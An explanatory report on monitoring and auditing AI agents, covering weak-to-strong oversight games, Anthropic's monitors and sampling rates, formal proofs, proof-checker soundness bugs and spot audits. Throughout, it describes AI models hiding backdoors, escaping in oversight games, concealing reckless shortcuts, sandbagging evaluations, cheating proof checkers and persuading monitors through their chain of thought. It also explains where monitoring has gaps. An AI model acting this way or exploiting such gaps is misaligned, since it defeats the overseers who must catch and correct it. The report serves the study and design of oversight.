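Researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Burns and colleagues introduced one branch, weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. They investigated whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more capable than the weaker model.

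Their question concerns training, and a good answer for training can cause problems for monitoring. If the strong model has become more capable than its supervisor, it will often be right when the two disagree. A weak monitor that flags every disagreement will then raise many false alarms, and one that defers to the stronger model will miss misconduct. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Kenton and colleagues addressed judging directly in 2024, studying when weak language models can judge strong ones effectively and when this breaks down.

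Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the size of the gap. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to maintain oversight and an opponent tries to defeat it. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability of a win:

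probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

The same formula shows how quickly the weaker monitor in the worked example could lose its advantage. A monitor that catches 75 per cent of harmful acts is, in these terms, about 191 points ahead of the agent. The table shows what happens if a new agent closes that lead while the existing check still misses 20 per cent and the weaker monitor's misses remain independent:

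| Points the agent gains on the weaker monitor | Weaker monitor misses | Joint miss rate with the existing check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 7.4% |
| 120 | 40% | 8% |
| 200 | 51% | 10.3% |
| 400 | 77% | 15.4% |

Once the agent has gained about 120 points, the strong related monitor is as good a choice as the weak one, if the strong monitor's figures haven't changed. A better agent would probably get more past both that monitor and the existing check. But the operator can upgrade a strong monitor with each new release, which isn't possible with a monitor that is trusted because it is weak.

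### Results from four oversight games

A model that becomes more capable in general doesn't necessarily improve by the same amount at oversight. Engels and colleagues compared models' ratings in each game with their general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected that a model below some level of ability couldn't play the game at all, that its rating would then rise steadily, and that it would eventually play so well that further ability made no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the four oversight games, it matters most whether the overseer's rating rises faster than that of the model it oversees.

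In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same as their ability increased. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, with another model as narrator. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers barely did better than less capable ones.

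The fourth game, Backdoor Code, is the closest to checking a coding agent. The opponent hides a flaw in a program so that it passes the original tests but gives a wrong output on an input the opponent has chosen. The guard then sees the code without its comments and looks for hidden behaviour. General ability helped opponents more than guards, because more capable opponents wrote more backdoors that worked. Once a backdoor worked, a more capable opponent was no more likely to get it past the guard. This is encouraging for weak monitors, although the backdoors were often obvious to people, and a real one might be spread over several files.

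Engels and colleagues also examined nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees a still stronger one. Suppose a guard's rating is 400 points higher than that of an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The guard then wins 50 per cent of the time against an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher than its own. Adding one intermediate model halfway between them creates two steps, each of which succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four equal steps, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 52 per cent of the time because it fails if any step fails.

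For each game, the researchers estimated the success rate with the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first guard:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks. The Backdoor Code figure seems to rely on extrapolating the fitted lines beyond the models tested, since even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest guards.

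The estimates also assume that the steps fail independently, but a mistake in one step could carry over to the next. The models deceived because their prompts told them to, and the researchers acknowledge that models trained to deceive would be a more realistic test. The results are therefore better evidence that a wide gap is a problem than of how large the problem is for a particular monitor.

In nested oversight, the operator trusts the first model because it is weak, but trusts the second, stronger model only because the first found nothing wrong with it.

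### Evidence, time and tools

An operator can help a weaker monitor without replacing it by giving it tools that reduce how much it needs to understand. A monitor that only reads the login code has to recognise that the default key is dangerous, whereas one that can run the service could try to forge a session token with each key on a list of known defaults. If a forged token works, the monitor can report it without understanding much about cryptography. *Confirmation bias* also notes that researchers have found several cases where feedback from small, specialised checking models improved a strong model's performance.

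More evidence can also help a monitor, because some misconduct looks harmless one step at a time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, says that Anthropic caught several attacks from compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests.

But extra evidence can mislead a monitor if the agent wrote it. The news site Diario TI (2026) describes a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about an incident with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 per cent when it could not. The chain of thought had apparently persuaded the monitor that the actions were justified. This is a single incident, but it suggests that an operator should test a weaker monitor with and without the agent's chain of thought. A network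 log is safer extra evidence because the agent can't use it to justify its actions.

A monitor can most easily be given extra time when it reviews work after the fact and nobody is waiting for the verdict. It can then check a transcript several times, although Song's experiment suggests that repeated reviews by one model still miss many errors.

A weaker monitor can also get help from stronger models, as in Debate. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges became more accurate by interacting with a stronger model. This works only if the stronger models expose each other's mistakes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models a judge who consults two advisers, including the common case in which both are more capable than the judge. It assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer the advisers agree on. If that is realistic, the judge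 will almost always accept an error that both advisers share.

These aids can also weaken the argument for trusting the monitor. A model that cannot deceive its users when it reads one transcript at a time might be able to do so with tools, hours of computing time and a memory of earlier cases. The operator therefore has to assess the monitor together with everything it can use.

### Anthropic's older models as monitors

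Anthropic monitors internal use of its models with weaker models than the ones being watched, according to Diario TI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July, when the most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal system known as Model 2. According to ai.rud.is, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the output of internal agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed some of the traffic with the prompts included. Further filtering removed false alarms and left about 50 cases a week for researchers to examine.

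The monitors are considerably less capable than the system they check. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, as worth several ordinary releases. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The monitors' weakness offers some protection against collusion, but little against blind spots shared by all Claude models, because the monitors are Claude models too.

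Outsiders can't tell where these monitors fall in the trade-off between accuracy and independence. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial examples of attacks but not how many of those flagged examples reach a person. Later filters can discard an example that the monitor flagged correctly, so the whole system could miss a much larger share of attacks than the monitor alone.

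A monitor also can't catch anything in traffic it doesn't check. Anthropic sampled only 0.2 per cent of the traffic in which the cyber incidents that worried it most occurred. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, announced that the company had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. According to Diario TI, METR concluded that the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and less because of the safeguards. METR also criticised gaps in coverage and human reviews that came days late. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed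 or redacted the review but made no redactions.

### Testing whether a model is too weak to scheme

An earlier risk report from Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to later catastrophes. It included sections on the reasons for trusting automated monitors and on the model's limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. The August report claims more broadly that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight.

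According to thezvi, the evidence for this is that the models are bad at reasoning out of sight, at leaving things out of their chain of thought, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. thezvi agrees that the claim is probably true for now, but objects that this evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them.

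According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. They may also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, which could improve a model's chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Choosing monitors for their weakness adds another incentive to sandbag, because a model that appears incapable of deception is more likely to be chosen.

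A calculation shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can scheme. The test gives a low score to 95 per cent of models that can't scheme and 20 per cent of models that can. After a low score, the chance that the model can scheme falls to 2.3 per cent. But if models that can scheme usually recognise the test, and 80 per cent of them get a low score, the chance falls only to 8.6 per cent.

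The problem is less serious for models far below the threshold. To fake a low score convincingly, a model needs some of the abilities the test is supposed to measure. It has to recognise the test, work out which result would serve it, and underperform without being detected. If a model can't do these things, its low score reflects its real ability. Results are therefore most doubtful for models near the threshold, which are also the most useful as monitors.

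Reading what a model writes during a test isn't enough to tell whether it suspects one. The natural language autoencoder detected signs that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic later used as a monitor, sometimes suspected a test without saying so. Recognising a test is only one of the skills that scheming requires, and the finding doesn't show that Opus 4.6 underperformed. Evidence from a model's internals can reveal some unspoken suspicions, and more realistic tests are harder to recognise, but Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of test recognition are imperfect.

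If Anthropic is right that even Mythos 5 lacks strong covert capabilities, Mythos 5 would be about as safe a monitor as Opus 4.6, and more capable. Using Opus 4.6 protects against the possibility that Anthropic is wrong about Mythos 5. An older model that lags further behind is more likely to be safe if Anthropic is wrong, but it is also likely to miss more misconduct.

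## Formal proofs and fixed rules

A language model used as a monitor, whether strong or weak, relies on judgement it learned in training. Formal verification replaces that judgement with mathematical proof, which can show that a program meets its specification.

Formal verification has four parts: a specification of what the program must do, the program itself, a proof and a proof checker. The proof is a chain of small logical steps showing that the program meets the specification. The proof checker is another, usually small, program that checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. An expert can take months to find a proof, but checking it is mechanical.

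Lean and Dafny come up often in work on AI. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant with a small core checker called the kernel. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes the specification and some hints beside the code, and an automatic solver fills in most of the proof steps.

### Proving that a balance never becomes negative

A bank's transfer routine is small enough to verify by hand. Account A holds a pounds, account B holds b pounds, and a customer wants to move x pounds from A to B. A coding agent writes a routine that first compares x with a. If x is no more than a, the routine subtracts x from A and adds it to B. Otherwise it does nothing. The specification requires that if neither balance is negative before the transfer, neither is negative afterwards.

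The proof must cover every possible a, b and x. If x is more than a, nothing changes, so neither balance becomes negative. If x is at most a, A's new balance is a − x, which is at least zero. B's new balance is b + x, but the proof fails here because x might be negative. With a = 100, b = 20 and x = −50, the routine leaves A with 150 pounds and B with −30. A customer could therefore take money from a stranger by "sending" a negative amount, and tests that use only positive amounts would not reveal this flaw.

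The agent adds a condition that x must be at least zero. Now b + x is the sum of two nonnegative numbers, so the proof is complete and the checker accepts it.

Much remains unproved. A routine that does nothing would also meet this specification, and so would one that takes x from A and never pays it to B. The specification does not require that A's owner asked for the transfer. The proof also assumes that the routine runs alone. If two transfers from A run at the same moment, both may pass the comparison before either subtracts anything, which can leave A overdrawn. The proof also treats balances as ordinary whole numbers, but a computer stores them in a fixed number of bits, and a sum that is too large can wrap round and become negative. Engineers can extend the specification and the proof to cover each of these problems, but only if someone has thought of it.

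### How a proof checker differs from other monitors

A proof checker was not trained on code templates, so it does not inherit a model's blind spots. It also ignores comments and explanations, so the written reasoning that apparently persuaded Anthropic's monitor that Mythos 5's actions were justified would have no effect on it. It has no aims, so an operator need not worry that it will cover for the agent. The operator can even accept a proof from an AI system that nobody trusts, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it.

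Testing examines only a sample of cases, so an agent can limit its misconduct to the cases that aren't tested. A proof covers every input within its specification. Once the transfer routine was corrected, no amount an agent could choose would overdraw an account, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

These advantages apply only to the checker. A person or a model still has to supply the specification and the assumptions, and may make the same mistake as the code's author.

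### When the specification has the same gap as the code

Suppose the coding agent in the login example also writes the specification, which requires the service to accept a session token only if it has a valid signature made with the service's key. The code meets this requirement and the checker accepts the proof, but the key is still the default one from the template. The agent left the need for a secret key out of both the code and the specification, for the same reason.

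The specification acts as a second monitor, and it fails together with the code when the agent omits the same requirement from both. The proof then succeeds and gives the operator unwarranted confidence. Having a different author write the specification helps only if that author notices requirements the agent missed.

An audit found gaps of this kind in a compression library that has proofs in Lean. According to discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the proved code itself contained no errors. One bug let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every such proof assumes to be correct.

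Proofs about software that controls physical equipment also assume that the equations describing the equipment are accurate. To prove that a controller never lets a battery overheat, engineers need equations for how the battery heats and cools. If those equations leave out what happens when a coolant channel is blocked, the battery can overheat even though the proof is valid. Ten proofs based on the same equations would all have this gap, even if ten different checkers had approved them.

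### Bugs in proof checkers

Proof checkers are programs, so they have bugs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make the checker accept any statement, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Almost every major proof assistant has had one. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges soundness bugs in Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean, and in many others. Designers keep kernels small to leave fewer places for these bugs.

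In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). That bug depended on an unusual feature of Lean, which lets a proof file run its own code while Lean reads it. A malicious file can use this to interfere with the checker. The tool Comparator guards against such interference by running the untrusted file separately and passing on only the finished proof. It stopped the first bug but not the second.

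On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have long believed this but have not proved it. Lean accepted Kumar's false proof. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of nested definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

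Independent checkers are meant to catch kernel bugs like this one. Chris Bailey wrote one of them, nanoda, in a different programming language, and it did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped. But the week-old version that examined Kumar's proof had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept an expression Lean's kernel never inspected, so the proof got past both. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

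Fooling both Lean and nanoda required two bugs instead of one, and the current version of nanoda rejected Kumar's proof. But multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would overstate the protection, because the proof was designed to trigger two separate bugs. Bug reports can help an attacker do this. Someone had publicly reported the nanoda bug a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

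Lean lists at least four kernels, or proof checkers, and runs a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit another. The Arena gives every checker the same valid and invalid proofs, including a false one that a checker called nanoda used to accept. When two checkers disagree, at least one has a bug. But the number of checkers overstates their variety because, as with language models, checkers with different names can share an ancestor. One checker, sonanoda, began as a copy of nanoda's code, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*. It rejected all 49 of the Arena's invalid proofs, but it could still share any nanoda bug that those proofs don't trigger.

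Tools such as Dafny also depend on automatic solvers, which are much larger than a kernel. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, by the company TBTL, describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver, that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier.

AI is making soundness bugs easier to find, for defenders and attackers alike. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet on whether, within a year, an AI-generated false proof will get past expert reviewers for at least two days. One expects it to, because developers train models by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, and such training has repeatedly taught models to cheat. The other agrees that this training will lead models to cheat, but thinks that cheating requires unusual code, which reviewers with good tools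 can recognise. Even a checker with no learned blind spots can therefore have bugs that a model learns to exploit.

### How much verified code AI can write

For decades, writing proofs took so much work that formal verification was limited to a few critical systems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measures how much language models have changed this. Vericoding means writing a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. Models succeeded on 27 per cent of the Lean tasks and 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks. Dafny's solver does much of the proving automatically, which probably explains part of the gap. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

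In an easier test, DafnyBench, a model must restore the hints that the solver needs after researchers have removed them from a finished Dafny program. The best single model reached about 89 per cent. The benchmark paper describes progress from 68 to 96 per cent in just over a year, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 per cent counts every program that at least one of the models solved.

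Newer models probably do better on both tests. But both tests supply the specification, so neither measures how often an AI system would leave out a requirement when it writes its own. They also use short, self-contained programs instead of large codebases.

A low success rate is less dangerous in writing proofs than in ordinary monitoring. When a model fails to produce a proof, the checker rejects the attempt and the operator knows that the code is unverified, whereas a language model monitor that misses a flaw gives the operator no warning. A failed proof can still cause delay or leave the operator unable to use a correct program for now.

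### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

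The warning proved correct within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. This was a small common-mode failure. OpenAI withdrew all three manuscripts and revised 14 more to correct arguments or clarify conditions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

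Without a Lean proof, a reader has to rely on somebody's judgement, and judgements differ. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the model labelled at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". It takes an expert to settle whether that is right. A proof checker's output needs much less interpretation, but it applies only to the formal statement and proof.

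A proof checker's guarantee does not necessarily apply to the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, but it wrote a different, correct proof, which Lean accepted. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might conclude that the original was sound.

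Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. One step in the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. Another step has a different bound and argument in the Lean proof. They do not claim the paper is wrong, only that the Lean proof does not verify it. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

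An operator faces the same gap when a coding agent hands over verified code with a summary in plain English. The proof covers the code and the formal specification. If the summary overstates what the specification requires, the checker will not detect this, so somebody has to read the specification itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend proof from individual programs to the conduct of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification. An AI system that manages an electricity grid, for example, would have to supply a proof with each plan, and operators would carry out only the plans whose proofs passed. Above some level of risk or capability,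 developers would have to show that their systems are safe, as developers of critical infrastructure already must, instead of leaving others to show that they are dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such guarantees could be feasible and that the systems could remain competitive.

Critics accept the logic but doubt that anyone can build the model of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about starting conditions than engineers can collect. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proving a molecule harmless would require quantum chemistry and a nearly complete understanding of the human body, when scientists do not yet know what much of human RNA does. It endorses verified software,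 but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Chip design also gives reason for caution. Engineers have used proof there for decades, but they still rely heavily on simulation to check whole chips. In one case published in 2023, proving that a chip divides numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing, even after engineers had split the problem into easier parts.

One supporter agrees with most of Dickson's specific objections but draws a different conclusion. Formal methods spread slowly when attackers were weaker and people had to write the proofs. Over the next decade, attackers will probably have much more powerful AI, and defenders will have AI that is much better at mathematics. The vericoding results and OpenAI's manuscripts support the prediction about mathematics and counter the objection that proofs take too much work. But better mathematics does not by itself supply missing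 facts about cells or the weather, or settle whether anyone can express "safe" as a formal specification, which many researchers doubt.

The most prominent attempt to put the idea into practice is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original plan for the £59 million programme. One part was to develop tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A second part, on machine learning, was to develop AI that could use them. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the second part, for which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without its help.

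Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme from Dalrymple. Under its revised thesis, from May 2026, the programme puts more effort into tools and applies them to cybersecurity. ARIA has also announced £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct, with targets that include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme's stated goal still includes energy grids and clinical trials as possible demonstrations, but the new emphasis favours software, where Dickson's objection is weakest because people designed the rules software runs on.

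### Rule programs

Many useful checks need no proof. A rule program tests a fixed condition, such as whether the payee on a payment matches the payee on the invoice, or whether a transfer exceeds £1,000. In the login example, a few lines of code could block the release if the signing key is on a list of known defaults. Such a program takes almost no computing power, gives the same result every time for the same input, and is short enough for a person to read in full. Like a proof checker, it does not use the agent's explanation.

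Fixed rules can also catch misleading proofs. Comparator checks that a model proved the statement it was asked to prove, rather than an easier one. Another simple check is to list every assumption behind a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a flaw in one of Lean's text-handling functions to produce a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean marked the proof as correct, but a list of its assumptions would have exposed an extra one.

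A rule covers only what its author wrote. An agent that may not transfer more than £1,000 at a time can make twenty transfers of £900. A daily limit prevents that, but not the same transfers spread over several weeks. A list of default keys catches only the keys on it. If a language model writes the rules, it may omit the rule against default keys for the same reason that the coding agent used a default key.

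Some requirements are also hard to write as rules. Lean Pool, a collection of 129 Lean projects with 900,009 lines of code, doesn't require the demanding human review that Lean's main mathematics library does. According to its entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it uses rule-based programs and a language model's judgement instead. The programs can confirm that no proof has a gap marked for later completion. It is harder to write a rule for whether a definition captures the intended idea, and if a language model decides this, the check again has blind spots learned in training.

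Formal proof can make a rule program more reliable. A company cannot prove that its coding agent will behave well, but it can prove that the few lines of code enforcing a transfer limit never let a larger payment through, whatever the agent requests. This protects the company only if every payment must pass through that code and the agent cannot change it.

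## Spot audits by people

A rule program can enforce only conditions somebody has written down. A person who reads an agent's work closely may notice a problem nobody anticipated, but people read slowly, so a spot audit covers only a sample of cases.

An audit can catch a particular harmful act in time to undo it, estimate how much the automatic monitors miss, and deter misconduct if the monitored system expects an audit and has something to lose. A random sample large enough to give a good estimate may have almost no chance of catching a particular act.

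### What a random sample can find

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share q of cases, and an auditor reads n cases chosen at random. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in a fraction q of cases, an auditor must read about 3/q randomly chosen cases. If the behaviour occurs in 1 case in 10,000, that is about 30,000 cases. If the auditor recognises the behaviour only half the time, the number doubles to about 60,000.

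Random spot audits can miss very rare misconduct. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless shortcuts and, very rarely, was dishonest about them or tried to make them harder to notice. Automated monitoring found such concealment in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of the model's outputs. At that rate, a person would have to read at least 1.5 million randomly chosen outputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one example.

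The formula also implies that if n randomly chosen cases are all clean, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the behaviour occurs in less than 3/n of cases. After 3,000 clean cases, that limit is 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 harmful acts in a million cases.

Random samples are much better for estimating the rate of common problems than for catching rare ones. Suppose agents perform a million acts a month that the monitors pass, and 2 per cent of these break some minor rule. An auditor who reads 3,000 of the acts at random will find about 60 violations and can put the true share at roughly 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the amount of traffic, so 3,000 acts would give almost the same precision for a hundred million. But the chance that the sample includes one particular act would fall from 0.3 to 0.003 per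 cent. The auditor would have to read half of the million acts to have an even chance of catching a particular one.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic uses sampling for its AI monitors as well as its human reviewers. According to ai.rud.is, its August 2026 Risk Report gives these rates for internal use of its models:

| Internal traffic | Share that an AI monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
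| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent software | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The cyber incidents that most worried Anthropic came from the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent, where an AI monitor had a 1 in 500 chance of reading any single act. An act was even less likely to reach a person, because the monitor had to flag it and a later filter had to let it through. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful acts it reads and the filter keeps 80 per cent of those, a harmful act has about a 0.14 per cent chance of reaching a person.

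thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed three cases of hacking during evaluations only in a large retrospective review that it began because of events at OpenAI. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asks again whether anybody noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, which the company's earlier reply had not addressed. The office also asks who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. A company that keeps complete records can search them again when it learns what to look for, but by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

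### Repeated acts and deterrence

Sampling is more effective against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If each harmful act has a 0.2 per cent chance of being read, the chance that somebody has read at least one reaches 50 per cent after about 350 acts and 95 per cent after about 1,500.

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably give its monitors more than one chance to catch it. If the model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37 per cent, so it is more likely to attack never or at least twice. This helps where monitors read most of the traffic, but at a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, a second attack only raises the chance of reading an attack to 0.4 per cent. A model that plans ahead could also attack once and stop.

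Audits can deter an AI system only if detection would frustrate its aims, for example because its developer would retrain it. An employee may behave well for a similar reason, the fear of losing a job. The coding agent that left a default key in place had not identified this as an error, so no rate of auditing would have deterred it.

An agent that does have such aims must also be unable to predict which acts people will audit. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover some agent use, in ways a sufficiently aware model could predict. When the company asked Mythos Preview to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, the model did not name these gaps, but a later model might. If auditors choose at random from all the agent's acts after they happen, the agent cannot predict which ones will be checked.

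### Random, risk-weighted and flagged-only samples

An auditor can draw cases from all traffic at random, concentrate on the kinds of case that seem most dangerous, or read only what the monitors flag. Suppose agents perform a million acts, of which 100 are harmful. The monitors flag 10,000 acts, including 90 of the harmful ones. Of the ten that every monitor missed, five are among 10,000 unflagged acts that involve keys, logs or permissions. An auditor who reads 1,000 acts and recognises every harmful one would find, on average:

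| Where the 1,000 acts come from | Harmful acts found | Of these, missed by every monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All acts, at random | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Unflagged acts involving keys, logs or permissions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flagged acts | 9 | 0 |

Reading flagged acts catches the most misconduct, so it is a sensible use of most of an auditor's time. But it can never reveal harmful acts that every monitor missed, because those acts were not flagged. Even if auditors read all 10,000 flagged acts, they would confirm 90 harmful ones and have no sign of the other ten.

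Risk-weighted sampling finds shared misses more efficiently if the operator can guess where they are. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends monitoring an agent that checks loan applications more heavily than one that summarises meetings. Users' reactions can also guide sampling. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour, so an auditor who sampled those conversations could find the same number of violations in about half as many.

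In the example, however, the other five missed acts look ordinary, so an auditor who reads only dangerous-looking cases will never find them. If a language model chooses those cases, it may also miss the same acts as the monitors. The operator can avoid this by giving every act some chance of selection and recording that chance. A harmful act found in a group sampled at 10 per cent represents about ten such acts, and one found in a group sampled at 0.1 per cent represents about 1,000. The resulting estimate of the total number of harmful acts is right on average, but it can vary widely when the auditor finds only one or two.

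### How cases reach Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic's regular human review comes close to sampling only flagged cases. In the April update, one of its AI monitors flagged about 1 per cent of internal traffic. A second stage discarded 95 per cent of those flags, and a summarising tool then chose the most worrying cases for researchers to read. A METR staff member who tested the system found an attack strategy that the monitor almost never flagged. Researchers who read only flagged cases would miss nearly all such attacks.

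The later stages can also discard acts that the monitor caught. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers through this process, probably because the second stage focuses on more catastrophic risks.

To check the models that monitor training and score behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had deliberately falsified a score. Reading transcripts chosen this way is the right kind of test for shared misses, but the sample was small. If the researchers spent 40 hours, a third of it on randomly chosen transcripts at five minutes each, they would have read about 160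 of those. Even if all 160 had been clean, that would only rule out misses in more than about 2 per cent of transcripts.

A review that depends on flags also fails if the flags stop. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how this happened between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside contractors were rating Anthropic's models through a system in which one setting disabled both the filter for dangerous biological requests and the record of what the filter would have flagged. A reviewer who reads only flagged cases can't distinguish such a period from one without misuse. An auditor could have discovered the fault by sending a single request that the filter should have blocked.

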